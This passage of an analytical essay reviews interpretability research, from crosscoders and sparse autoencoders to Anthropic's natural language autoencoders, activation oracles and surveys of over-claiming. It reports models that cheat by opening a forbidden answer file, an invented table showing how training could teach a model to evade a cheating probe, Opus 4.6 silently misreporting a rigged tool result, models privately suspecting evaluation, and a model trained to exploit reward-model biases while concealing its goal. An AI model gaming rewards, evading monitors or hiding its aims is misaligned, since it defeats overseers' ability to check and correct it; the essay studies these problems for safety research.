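*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* later reported a serious flaw in crosscoders, which can attribute a concept to the chat model alone when both models have it. The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. This penalty grows with the lengths of uᵢ and vᵢ, so if the first model uses a feature only slightly, training may shrink uᵢ to zero because the lower penalty outweighs the lost accuracy. The feature then looks new when it isn't. The standard method made many such errors on Gemma 2, and the paper offers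 a way to measure the extent to which each feature is present in both models.

These tests compare a model before and after further training, when most of its features stay the same. The 2018 article also raised the question of comparing completely different models, a harder case that Anthropic has since worked on. Anthropic likens the task to checking a new foreign-language edition of a reference work for articles missing from the original, and the standard crosscoder to a basic bilingual dictionary.

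Model comparison now exists, and people other than its inventors have used and corrected it. It developed through shared directions, as the 2018 article had sketched. The atlas paper's plan to make similar visualisations comparable played no part. That paper also expressed the hope that its techniques would spread from images to text. By 2024 the transfer had gone the other way, with Surkov and colleagues applying sparse autoencoders from language-model research to images.

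### Training a model on its reasons

One 2018 proposal was to use human feedback on a model's reasoning to teach it to make the right decisions "for the right reasons". According to a footnote, this was technically possible because nearly all the methods behind the displays are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how to change the model's parameters to change what a display shows.

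In November 2026 Goodfire announced experiments with a similar aim. Booth reported in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that the researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file of the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded success, and the models learned to look at the file almost every time. The researchers then penalised cheating using a probe, a small model trained to recognise a pattern in another model's activations. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating. Early tests also suggested that the method could make models less likely to flatter users and discourage medical-image models from relying on misleading clues.

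This serves the purpose that Olah and colleagues described, but by a different method. Researchers decide in advance what the probe should detect, rather than looking at a display and rating the model's reasoning. That takes far less work than having a person inspect every answer, but it limits the feedback to problems that somebody has already thought of, and the 2018 proposal was partly meant for faults that are hard to notice. The evidence is also recent and comes from Goodfire, the company that developed the technique, which has so far tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects the signals to be cleaner in larger models.

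An invented example shows how training could teach a model to fool the probe, as Olah and colleagues had warned it might fool their displays. Suppose that a model's reward is its success rate minus the probe's reading:

| What the model does | Success rate | Probe's reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file, and the probe detects it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Solves the puzzles honestly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
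| Opens the file in a way the probe misses | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With the penalty, honest work receives a higher reward than detected cheating, as intended. But undetected cheating receives the highest reward, which will reinforce it if it occurs during training.

It is still unclear how often this happens. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that models partly evaded a probe under one training method but stayed detectable under another, so evasion is a risk but not inevitable.

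A sound experiment therefore needs a check that was not used in the training. The puzzles provide one, because researchers can record whether the model opened the file, regardless of the probe's reading. Flattery and hidden bias are harder to check, since no record shows for certain when they occurred. The warning has held up better than most of the proposals because it applies to probes as well as displays, and researchers can use it to decide what to measure.

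### How the proposals turned out

| Outcome | Proposed use | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by roughly the proposed method | Painting with learned concepts | Demonstrations by Goodfire and by Surkov and colleagues, using an image generator |
| Arrived by roughly the proposed method | Comparing models through shared directions (2018) | Crosscoders, since 2024 |
| Arrived by another method | Searching large image collections | Models such as CLIP, which match images with text |
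| Arrived by another method | Training a model on its reasons | Small experiments that use probes |
| Not arrived in any of this work | Comparing models with atlases (2019) | Crosscoders do the comparison without a map |
| Not arrived in any of this work | People rating a model's reasons in a display during training | Probes take the place of the display |
| Unsettled | Summarising an unknown dataset | Features that someone could count |

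The sorting involves some judgement. A strict reader could move painting to "another method", because Goodfire's tool has no classifier and doesn't optimise pixels. Vague proposals are also easier to fulfil. Almost any technique that finds a difference between two networks would count as "comparing models". The painting proposal described its steps, so it could have turned out wrong in more ways.

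### What was the speculation worth?

The uses proposed in Distill held up better than the methods. None of the uses that were adopted in practice depends on an activation atlas. This would be expected if uses reflect lasting needs, such as finding a picture or checking what training has changed, while methods have to compete with later ones. Nobody could have compared atlases with CLIP in 2019 because CLIP did not yet exist.

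A proposed use could have arrived without any help from the speculation. Image search would very likely have developed as it did even if nobody had published an atlas, and nothing in the record connects the two. The connection is better documented for painting and model comparison. Goodfire credits the 2018 article for its factors, and Nick Cammarata, the first name on Goodfire's post, had given feedback on the atlas. Olah helped write the note on crosscoders. In these cases, some of the same people, or people close to them, went on to work on problems the articles had recorded.

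The most useful thing Goodfire took from the articles was a method for grouping activations, which the 2018 article had not proposed using for painting. Someone who judged that article only by its list of future uses would miss this. Publishing the method and code in full may have helped later tools more than the forecasts did.

The unhedged claim about image search, "We could also use these atlases", combined two predictions. People did come to want to search by visual meaning, but atlases did not let them do it. A more careful version would have hedged the predictions separately: "People may want to search images by details that are hard to put into words. An atlas might be one way to do it, but we have not tried."

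## Are the promises made for newer methods better supported?

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that a newer method, sparse autoencoders, had extracted readable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model much larger than the networks in the Distill articles. The Anthropic team included Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who had both co-written the Distill articles. Some of the extracted features concerned deception, bias and biological weapons, so the paper had to address how they might be used for safety.

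### What Anthropic's 2024 paper showed

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces an activation vector for every token in every layer. The team trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the vectors from a layer halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

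To see what a feature does, the researchers clamped it, holding its activation at a fixed value while the model wrote. When they clamped the unsafe-code feature at five times the highest value they had observed, Claude wrote a short program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. It wrote the same program correctly without the clamp. When they clamped the scam-email feature at ten times its observed maximum, Claude wrote a fraudulent email that it would normally refuse to write.

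Clamping experiments are interventions, so they support a causal claim that the 2018 article could base only on attributions. But clamping a feature to five or ten times its maximum activation puts the model in a state that ordinary text probably never produces, and the feature may have a different effect at normal strength. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that although clamping a feature for hatred and slurs produced racist text, this does not mean the model would write such text in normal use.

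Scaling Monosemanticity also checked its attributions by switching features off one at a time, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Of the ten features with the largest effects when switched off, eight were also among the ten with the highest attributions, but only three were among the ten most active. The paper describes the example as "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts the method found nothing interesting.

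The paper makes more cautious claims about safety than either Distill article. It states that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. It warns that finding a feature for lying is not evidence that the model lies. It also lists claims that researchers might one day make, such as that suppressing certain features gives high assurance that a model won't help with weapons, and labels them as potential.

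A few phrases in "Scaling Monosemanticity" claim more than its evidence supports. One section is headed "Detecting and Correcting Deception using Features". The researchers had asked Claude to forget a word, and it said it had, although its design makes that impossible. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word. This corrected a false answer, but the researchers already knew the answer was false, so they had not used the feature to detect anything. They also do not report how often the feature is active when the model is being honest. The list of key results also states that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", although the team had studied one layer of one large model and admitted that it had no rigorous way to evaluate the features.

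Templeton and colleagues compared their autoencoder features with a simpler method in only a few cases. They subtracted the activations for one or more negative examples from those for positive ones, which gives a direction without an autoencoder. They couldn't interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model. They add that the comparison covers only settings with very few examples, and that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering.

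### Ten predictions and a score

Stephen Casper, who had led the study of 12 planted faults in an image network, published ten predictions on 5 May. On the day the paper appeared, he compared it with those predictions and gave it a score of −0.74 in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records the wording of all ten.

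| Prediction, shortened | Probability | Happened? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it seems coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A selected demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning a model through its features, better than standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
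| Showing that a model run through its autoencoder does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which might remove unwanted abilities | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies from reconstruction errors | 15% | No | −0.15 |
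| Making a model more robust by training it under disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the features | 5% | No | −0.05 |

For each event Casper gave probability p, the paper scored 1 − p points if the event happened and −p if it didn't. Its total is the number of events that happened minus the sum of all the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. A paper that did exactly as much as he expected would score zero.

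Writing predictions down first is a good defence against hindsight, because nobody can later call a result impressive if they had predicted it with near certainty. But the score is weak evidence that the paper disappointed. If the events were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave about a 1 in 3 chance that none of the last seven would happen. The sign of the score also depends on whether the experiments on safety features count towards the sixth prediction. Casper counted them towards the third but not the sixth, because they had not shown that the method could compete with others. If he had counted them towards both, the score would have been +0.26.

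The list is more informative than the total. Researchers had already done things like the first three items with other models, and Casper regarded none of the three as evidence that the method could compete with existing techniques. Most of the other seven would have required a comparison or a less convenient task. He told a commenter who considered the steering experiments practical that a fair test would start with a list of edits chosen by someone else. He also conceded that comparison is hard, because an autoencoder needs a lot of computing before it can be used.

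The market would resolve "Yes" if at least eight of the ten happened by 26 May 2025 for a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator invited anyone to argue for "Yes", then resolved it "No". Eight was a high threshold, so the result does not show how many of the ten had happened.

Casper praised the paper's experiments but accused Anthropic of overselling them. He believed the company's earlier publicity had contributed to a policy memo from a16z, a venture-capital firm, which claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of black-box models. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic had never called the problem solved, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, blamed a16z. Casper accepted much of this but maintained that unqualified sentences such as the one about "large models" encourage the misconception. The 2024 paper cannot have misled the memo's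 writers, though, because the memo was written first.

### Tests against simpler methods

The following year, several groups ran the comparisons that Casper had wanted. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes

score = w · x + b

from the raw activations x and flags a prompt if the score is high enough. Training sets the weights w from labelled examples. A probe can also use feature activations in place of x, ideally only a few of them.

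The experiment tested whether the probes still worked on prompts of a different kind from those in training. If every harmful prompt in the training data mentions weapons, for example, a probe might learn to detect weapons and then miss a request for help with fraud. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might avoid this because it has fewer accidental cues to learn from. In the experiment, however, probes on raw activations did better than probes on features. One possible reason is that the autoencoder discards part of every activation vector, so a probe that sees only the features can't use that part.

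The DeepMind team concluded that linear probes work very well and need little compute, and it gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". The team published the result as an informal post because they did not think it suited a paper. Negative results like this are easy to miss, and someone who read only the papers would have had a more favourable view of sparse autoencoders.

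Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for uses where features might have an advantage. Features at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations, detecting poor-quality datasets and building probes that read several tokens at once. The team then achieved similar results with simple methods that used no autoencoder. The tasks were therefore easier than they had seemed, and the features' success at them was a poor reason to build an autoencoder.

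*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanies the paper, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than the group's earlier ones. It also suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about, the kind of question Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as open in 2017. This matters because researchers usually compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations.

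These tests concern classification, and Kantamneni and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas an autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody thought of, as happened with the internal-conflict feature in 2024. To test that advantage, researchers need a task in which the people searching don't know what is wrong.

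### The dispute over timing

A month after DeepMind's post, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He "would bet strongly" that interpretability will get there within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He also reports that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

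The first of these is a forecast and the second is a target, though someone who remembers only "2027" may take the target for a forecast too. Both are hard to check because Amodei does not define "reliably" or say who would decide what counts as most problems. He does acknowledge that there is currently "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". His evidence of progress on that gap is an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively, but he doesn't compare them with the teams that worked without such tools.

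Some of the essay's other statements are too strong. It claims that every advance in interpretability increases the ability to diagnose models' problems, which is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind result. It also says Anthropic found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The essay omits the 2024 paper's report that about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Excluding those leaves roughly 12 million features.

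In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in May that the field should assume mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the parts of a network and how they work together, will fail. One of their arguments is that a large model's weights fill terabytes, so its behaviour probably can't be condensed into a paragraph. A short explanation would probably leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

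This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation that a person could hold in mind, and it should worry anyone who wants to certify a model as safe. It is less persuasive against diagnosis, because an engineer who asks why a model answered in Russian doesn't need to understand the rest of the model.

The other argument is the field's record. Hendrycks and Hiscott list feature visualisation, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and other methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to others. In another, a DeepMind team spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed a task, and the parts of the model they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

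The cases are real, but the conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" ignores partial successes and any returns that aren't practical. The article also opens with an overstatement, saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability when the DeepMind team had written only of research on sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop and that works with patterns across many units. They don't examine it for failures in the same way.

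Christopher Potts of Stanford University defended the field that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). In reply to the claim that networks are too complex to explain, he points out that people built them and can examine every part, unlike the organisms that biologists study. He also lists improvements that came from analysis, such as better designs for image networks. But his definition of interpretability includes informal study of how models behave, which is so broad that nearly any improvement that began with an investigation counts as a success.

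Potts concedes most of the sceptics' point about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internals. Potts writes that he still has no success story for interpretability in safety, and that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He drafted this for a sympathetic audience, at a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire organised.

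Nanda's case for pragmatic interpretability is easiest to see in the DeepMind post and the probing paper, both of which he co-wrote. In each, the researchers picked a task, ran the simplest method that might work and tested whether the newer one did better. When a linear probe won, they recommended the probe. Researchers can use this approach without settling whether networks can be fully reverse-engineered, and it gives them a reason to drop a method as well as to adopt one. Its weakness is that results depend on the tasks chosen, so a method may look useless for years if nobody has built a test for the problems it suits.

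### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, is the method in this group with the best evidence of practical use. It replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study:

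1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and it teaches the reconstructor to make fewer errors.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

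FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average vector)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The descriptions read like thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned to write that way, so their style is not evidence that the descriptions are true.

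### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the one obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and later found such examples in the data.

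This is much better evidence than an interesting description, because the training data could have proved the hypothesis wrong. The fault was also a real one that nobody had planted. It is still unclear how much the method improves on the baseline, because an engineer who saw English prompts with Russian answers might well have searched the training data for the same mismatch without reading any activations.

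In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces causal effects between features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, but did not claim that it had planned to deceive.

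They also used the method to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the method's description of any of them mentioned being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced such a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions they flagged 2 of 50, or 4%.

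Because a response is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions mentions evaluation, false alarms are likely. If one description in a thousand mentioned it by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged for that reason alone. Two cases in 50 are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. The experiments that changed the situation provide better evidence. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried, and steering the model towards or away from thoughts of testing moved the measure as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something. They did not compare it with a linear probe or with asking the model directly.

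### An audit with a known answer

For a controlled test, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. It had first been trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An automated agent had to discover the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

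Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which the team had not reliably observed with earlier tools. They also did better than the baselines when all agents could search all the data. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

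Some features of the test favoured the method:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located the concept of reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, though they did often mention individual biases. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose.
- They extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. That may be fair, but an agent without such tools can't earn this credit.
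- All the runs investigated the same model with the same hidden goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits, chiefly that its descriptions contain inventions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety.

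The compute required also limits how much of a transcript the method can cover. Applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens of description, and the authors consider this impractical for longer transcripts. An auditor must therefore choose which parts of a long transcript to apply the method to, and may choose the wrong ones.

### Activation oracles

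An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Why is the model about to change its mind?" In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), with Nanda as senior mentor, tried to reduce three known problems. Oracles hallucinate details and give answers too vague to be proved wrong. An oracle may also work out the original text from the activations and answer from that text, which reveals nothing that an ordinary reader of the text would have missed.

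The team improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and made the inserted activations stronger. On their own benchmark, where a score of zero is chance performance, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucinations at first became more common, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims, but the score for avoiding them then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. In their abstract, they call the gains in capability "marginal" and the gains in ease of use substantial, and they write that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

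Agreement between repeated answers helps to identify the reliable ones. An oracle asked to name a secret word was right 46.6% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy on those items was 94.3%, but they made up fewer than one in five. The method is useful to an investigator who wants a few good leads, but an auditor who needs to know about every case would get no answer for most of them.

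Earlier work had reported that oracles were close to guessing at detecting flattery, but Bauer and colleagues show in the same paper that this understated the oracles' ability. The oracle they tested tended to answer "No" whatever the question, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. The relative strength of "Yes" and "No" in its output still separated the cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet extra training on a set of narrow tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes.

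### Promises with a demonstrated use behind them

| Promise | Best evidence of use | Comparison with a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features will detect harmful requests | Tests on prompts unlike the training examples | Linear probes did better |
| Features can steer a model | Chosen examples in Claude 3 Sonnet | A few informal cases; no rigorous test in the 2024 paper |
| Descriptions of activations can suggest why a model misbehaves | Faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching; one planted goal | Better than baselines without training data; no gain over searching the pretraining data |
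| Descriptions can reveal an unspoken suspicion of being tested | The measure moved as expected when conditions changed | None with probes or direct questions |
| Oracles can answer open questions about activations | Better than asking the model itself on one task about backtracking | No better than linear probes on a set of narrow tasks |
| A scan can reliably detect most problems | None | None |

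The third promise is the best supported. Natural language autoencoders have given investigators hypotheses about a real model that other evidence then confirmed. Agents that used them also beat a baseline on a task with a known answer, and neither Distill article included such a comparison. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the method, but the company has released the training code and versions for open models, so other groups can test the method.

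To show that a tool detects faults reliably, researchers would need to test it on many models with different faults, and some with none, using auditors who don't know which is which. A test with a single planted goal can't show how often the tool misses something. Even if the auditors found the fault in all ten of ten faulty models, the true miss rate could still be about one in four.

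## How common is over-claiming?

The Distill articles and Anthropic's papers are prominent, and prominent papers may over-claim more or less often than ordinary ones, so measuring how common the problem is requires applying one rule to a large set of papers. The existing counts mostly cover how many papers use causal wording that goes beyond their method and how many include no tests with people.

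### Rating causal wording

The main attempt is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, who rated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of language models and other networks, dated 2021 to 2026. They used three levels of causal claim from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Association.** One thing predicts another, as when activations predict a chatbot's refusals.
2. **Intervention.** Changing one thing changes another, on average and under the tested conditions, as when altering those activations changes the refusal rate.
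3. **Counterfactual.** In one particular case, the result would have been different if something else had been different. For example, a chatbot that answered a harmful request would have refused it if a certain activation had been higher. The rating rules also put claims here that a part of the network is necessary for a behaviour, or is the only part responsible.

Each claim gets one level for what the method can establish and another for what the wording asserts. The score is the difference:

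gap = max(0, level of the claim − level of the method)

If a paper's claim is weaker than its method allows, the formula gives zero, so the study can't count under-claiming.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main rating under human oversight. It read each paper, copied out the claims and assigned the levels, using lists of typical words as a guide. "Correlates with" and "predicts" indicate level 1, "mediates" and "influences" level 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" level 3.

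### One paper, scored

Joshi and colleagues worked through five papers in detail as examples for the raters. One, which they don't name, is about where a language model stores facts. Its researchers traced which components affected the model's factual answers, then edited the model's weights and saw the answers change. Both are interventions, so the method is at level 2. The last two rows below are invented examples that show how the rules treat other cases.

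| Claim | Level of method | Level of claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component "mediates factual predictions" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The component "stores" the fact | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The component "may store" the fact | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The component "stores" the fact, when the only evidence is that its activations predict the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

"Stores" gets a higher level than "mediates" because it suggests that the fact is in that component and nowhere else. The edits show only that changing the component can change the answer. The hedge "may" doesn't affect the score because, under the rules, raters ignore hedges when they assign the level and record lower confidence instead.

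Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of sparse autoencoders by Chaudhary and Geiger as an example of careful wording. Chaudhary and Geiger write that the autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline", which describes the result of an intervention without making any claim about how the model works inside.

### About half, with wide uncertainty

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had wording above the level of the method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The other 86 had no gap, and one further claim had no valid score. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (72 of 135) as elsewhere (27 of 51), so the need to be brief in an abstract doesn't explain it. Papers that looked for circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, had an average rate of 64%, against 35% for applied papers, but there were only 16 circuit papers and 7 applied ones.

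The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 63%. Its width reflects the small number of papers, and the calculation assumes they are a random sample, although the team picked them to cover the main methods. The interval doesn't account for disagreement about the ratings, which was large.

To measure that disagreement, the team gave seven language models the same claims, papers and rules. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% (64 claims) for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% (122 claims) for Mistral Large, and all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48% of the claims. Results also varied for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims when a script sent it one fixed prompt per claim, nearly 12 points below its rate in the original, supervised sessions.

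Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the claim, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance as substantial agreement. The models mostly identified the kind of experiment a paper had done, but their ratings differed more on the strength of claims made with verbs like "represents".

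People checked little of this. They compared 43 claims from 12 papers with the originals, and 84% needed no correction. Most corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, and two concerned the method. This check shows that the claims are real quotations, but it is weak evidence that the levels are right. Joshi and colleagues also mention human rulings on about 25 of the example claims, but their agreement tables compare only language models with each other. They warn that these models were trained on much of the same interpretability literature and may have learned the field's ways of interpreting claims.

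### What the 53.5% measures

In the study, 36 claims rested on level 1 methods, 150 on level 2 methods, and none on level 3 methods. Every claim that a rater placed at level 3 therefore counted as a gap, however good the experiment was. The result depends heavily on whether words such as "encodes" belong at level 3.

Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their rating rules put it at level 3, while their checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. They also acknowledge that researchers often use the word loosely to mean that something can be read from the activations. In that sense, a paper that trained a probe and wrote "encodes" has claimed only what it showed. When the team removed the 12 gaps that rested solely on conventional verbs or on "the" in phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47%.

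A gap also doesn't mean a finding is wrong. Another of the five example papers described itself as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm a network had learned. It scored gaps of one and two levels, yet several groups had replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite their rate as evidence that the field's results are untrustworthy. They wanted to measure what a hurried reader, or a policymaker who sees only the abstract, might take away.

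The study is useful for that purpose. By its rule, between a third and two thirds of the claims are worded in a way that such a reader could take too strongly. The more precise figure of 53.5% deserves little weight.

### Do human raters agree any better?

In a related count, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions an experiment needs to support a causal claim. Two people rated the papers, and few stated such assumptions. For example, if researchers switch off one part of a network and a behaviour disappears, they have to assume that the change didn't disturb other parts that matter before they can conclude that this part normally produces the behaviour.

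In a first round, one person coded ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder found no explicit statement of them in the other four, which included Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. That paper was careful about safety uses, so a paper can hedge one kind of claim well and still leave the basis of another unstated.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely shows whether the main text has a particular section, so this result adds little to the one from the first ten papers.

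Lin and Liu also asked whether papers treat a good test score, such as one for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it settled the causal question. They found that 19 of the 30 papers did so when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 did when they resolved them the other way. Agreement between the two coders, on a scale similar to alpha, ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 depending on the question. People therefore had as much trouble as the language models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in deciding what a paper's wording commits it to. Lin and Liu chose their papers deliberately and say that the counts do not estimate how common the practice is.

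### Papers without tests on people

Other surveys cover explainable AI, a wider field that includes interpretability and methods that explain a model's answers without looking inside it. These surveys measure the share of papers that test their explanations on people. Whether a paper includes such a test is easier to establish than the causal level of a verb. The reported shares range from less than 1% to 22%.

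| Survey | Papers | Who read them | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 computer-science conferences, 2014–2020 | People | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from two recent years of three machine-learning conferences | A language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a large database | A keyword search, then people for 253 papers | 0.7% |

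Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) give the most careful of these counts in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They read the main text of 312 papers, but not the appendices, and found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Another 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively in some way. Overall, 22% of the papers tested their explanations on users, and about 5% tested them on experts in the relevant field.

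Papers that relied only on anecdotes became less common over the period, and quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%, so most of the added measurements didn't involve people.

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract and found 18,254. They kept only the 253 that also contained a phrase like "human evaluation", "user test" or "user feedback", and 16 of those were off topic. The team read the other 237 and found that 128 had tested their method on people. That is 54% of the papers they judged relevant, and 0.7% of the 18,254.

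The 0.7% is a minimum. The search terms did not include "user study", the most common name for such a test, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 40 doctors". Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, the rate would still be only 7%. That is a fair point about the size of the problem, but the paper's title over-claims by presenting a minimum as the actual rate.

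The large total also lowers the percentage. It includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, and some of these may only apply an existing method to, say, hospital data. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and researchers who introduce a method have more reason to test it.

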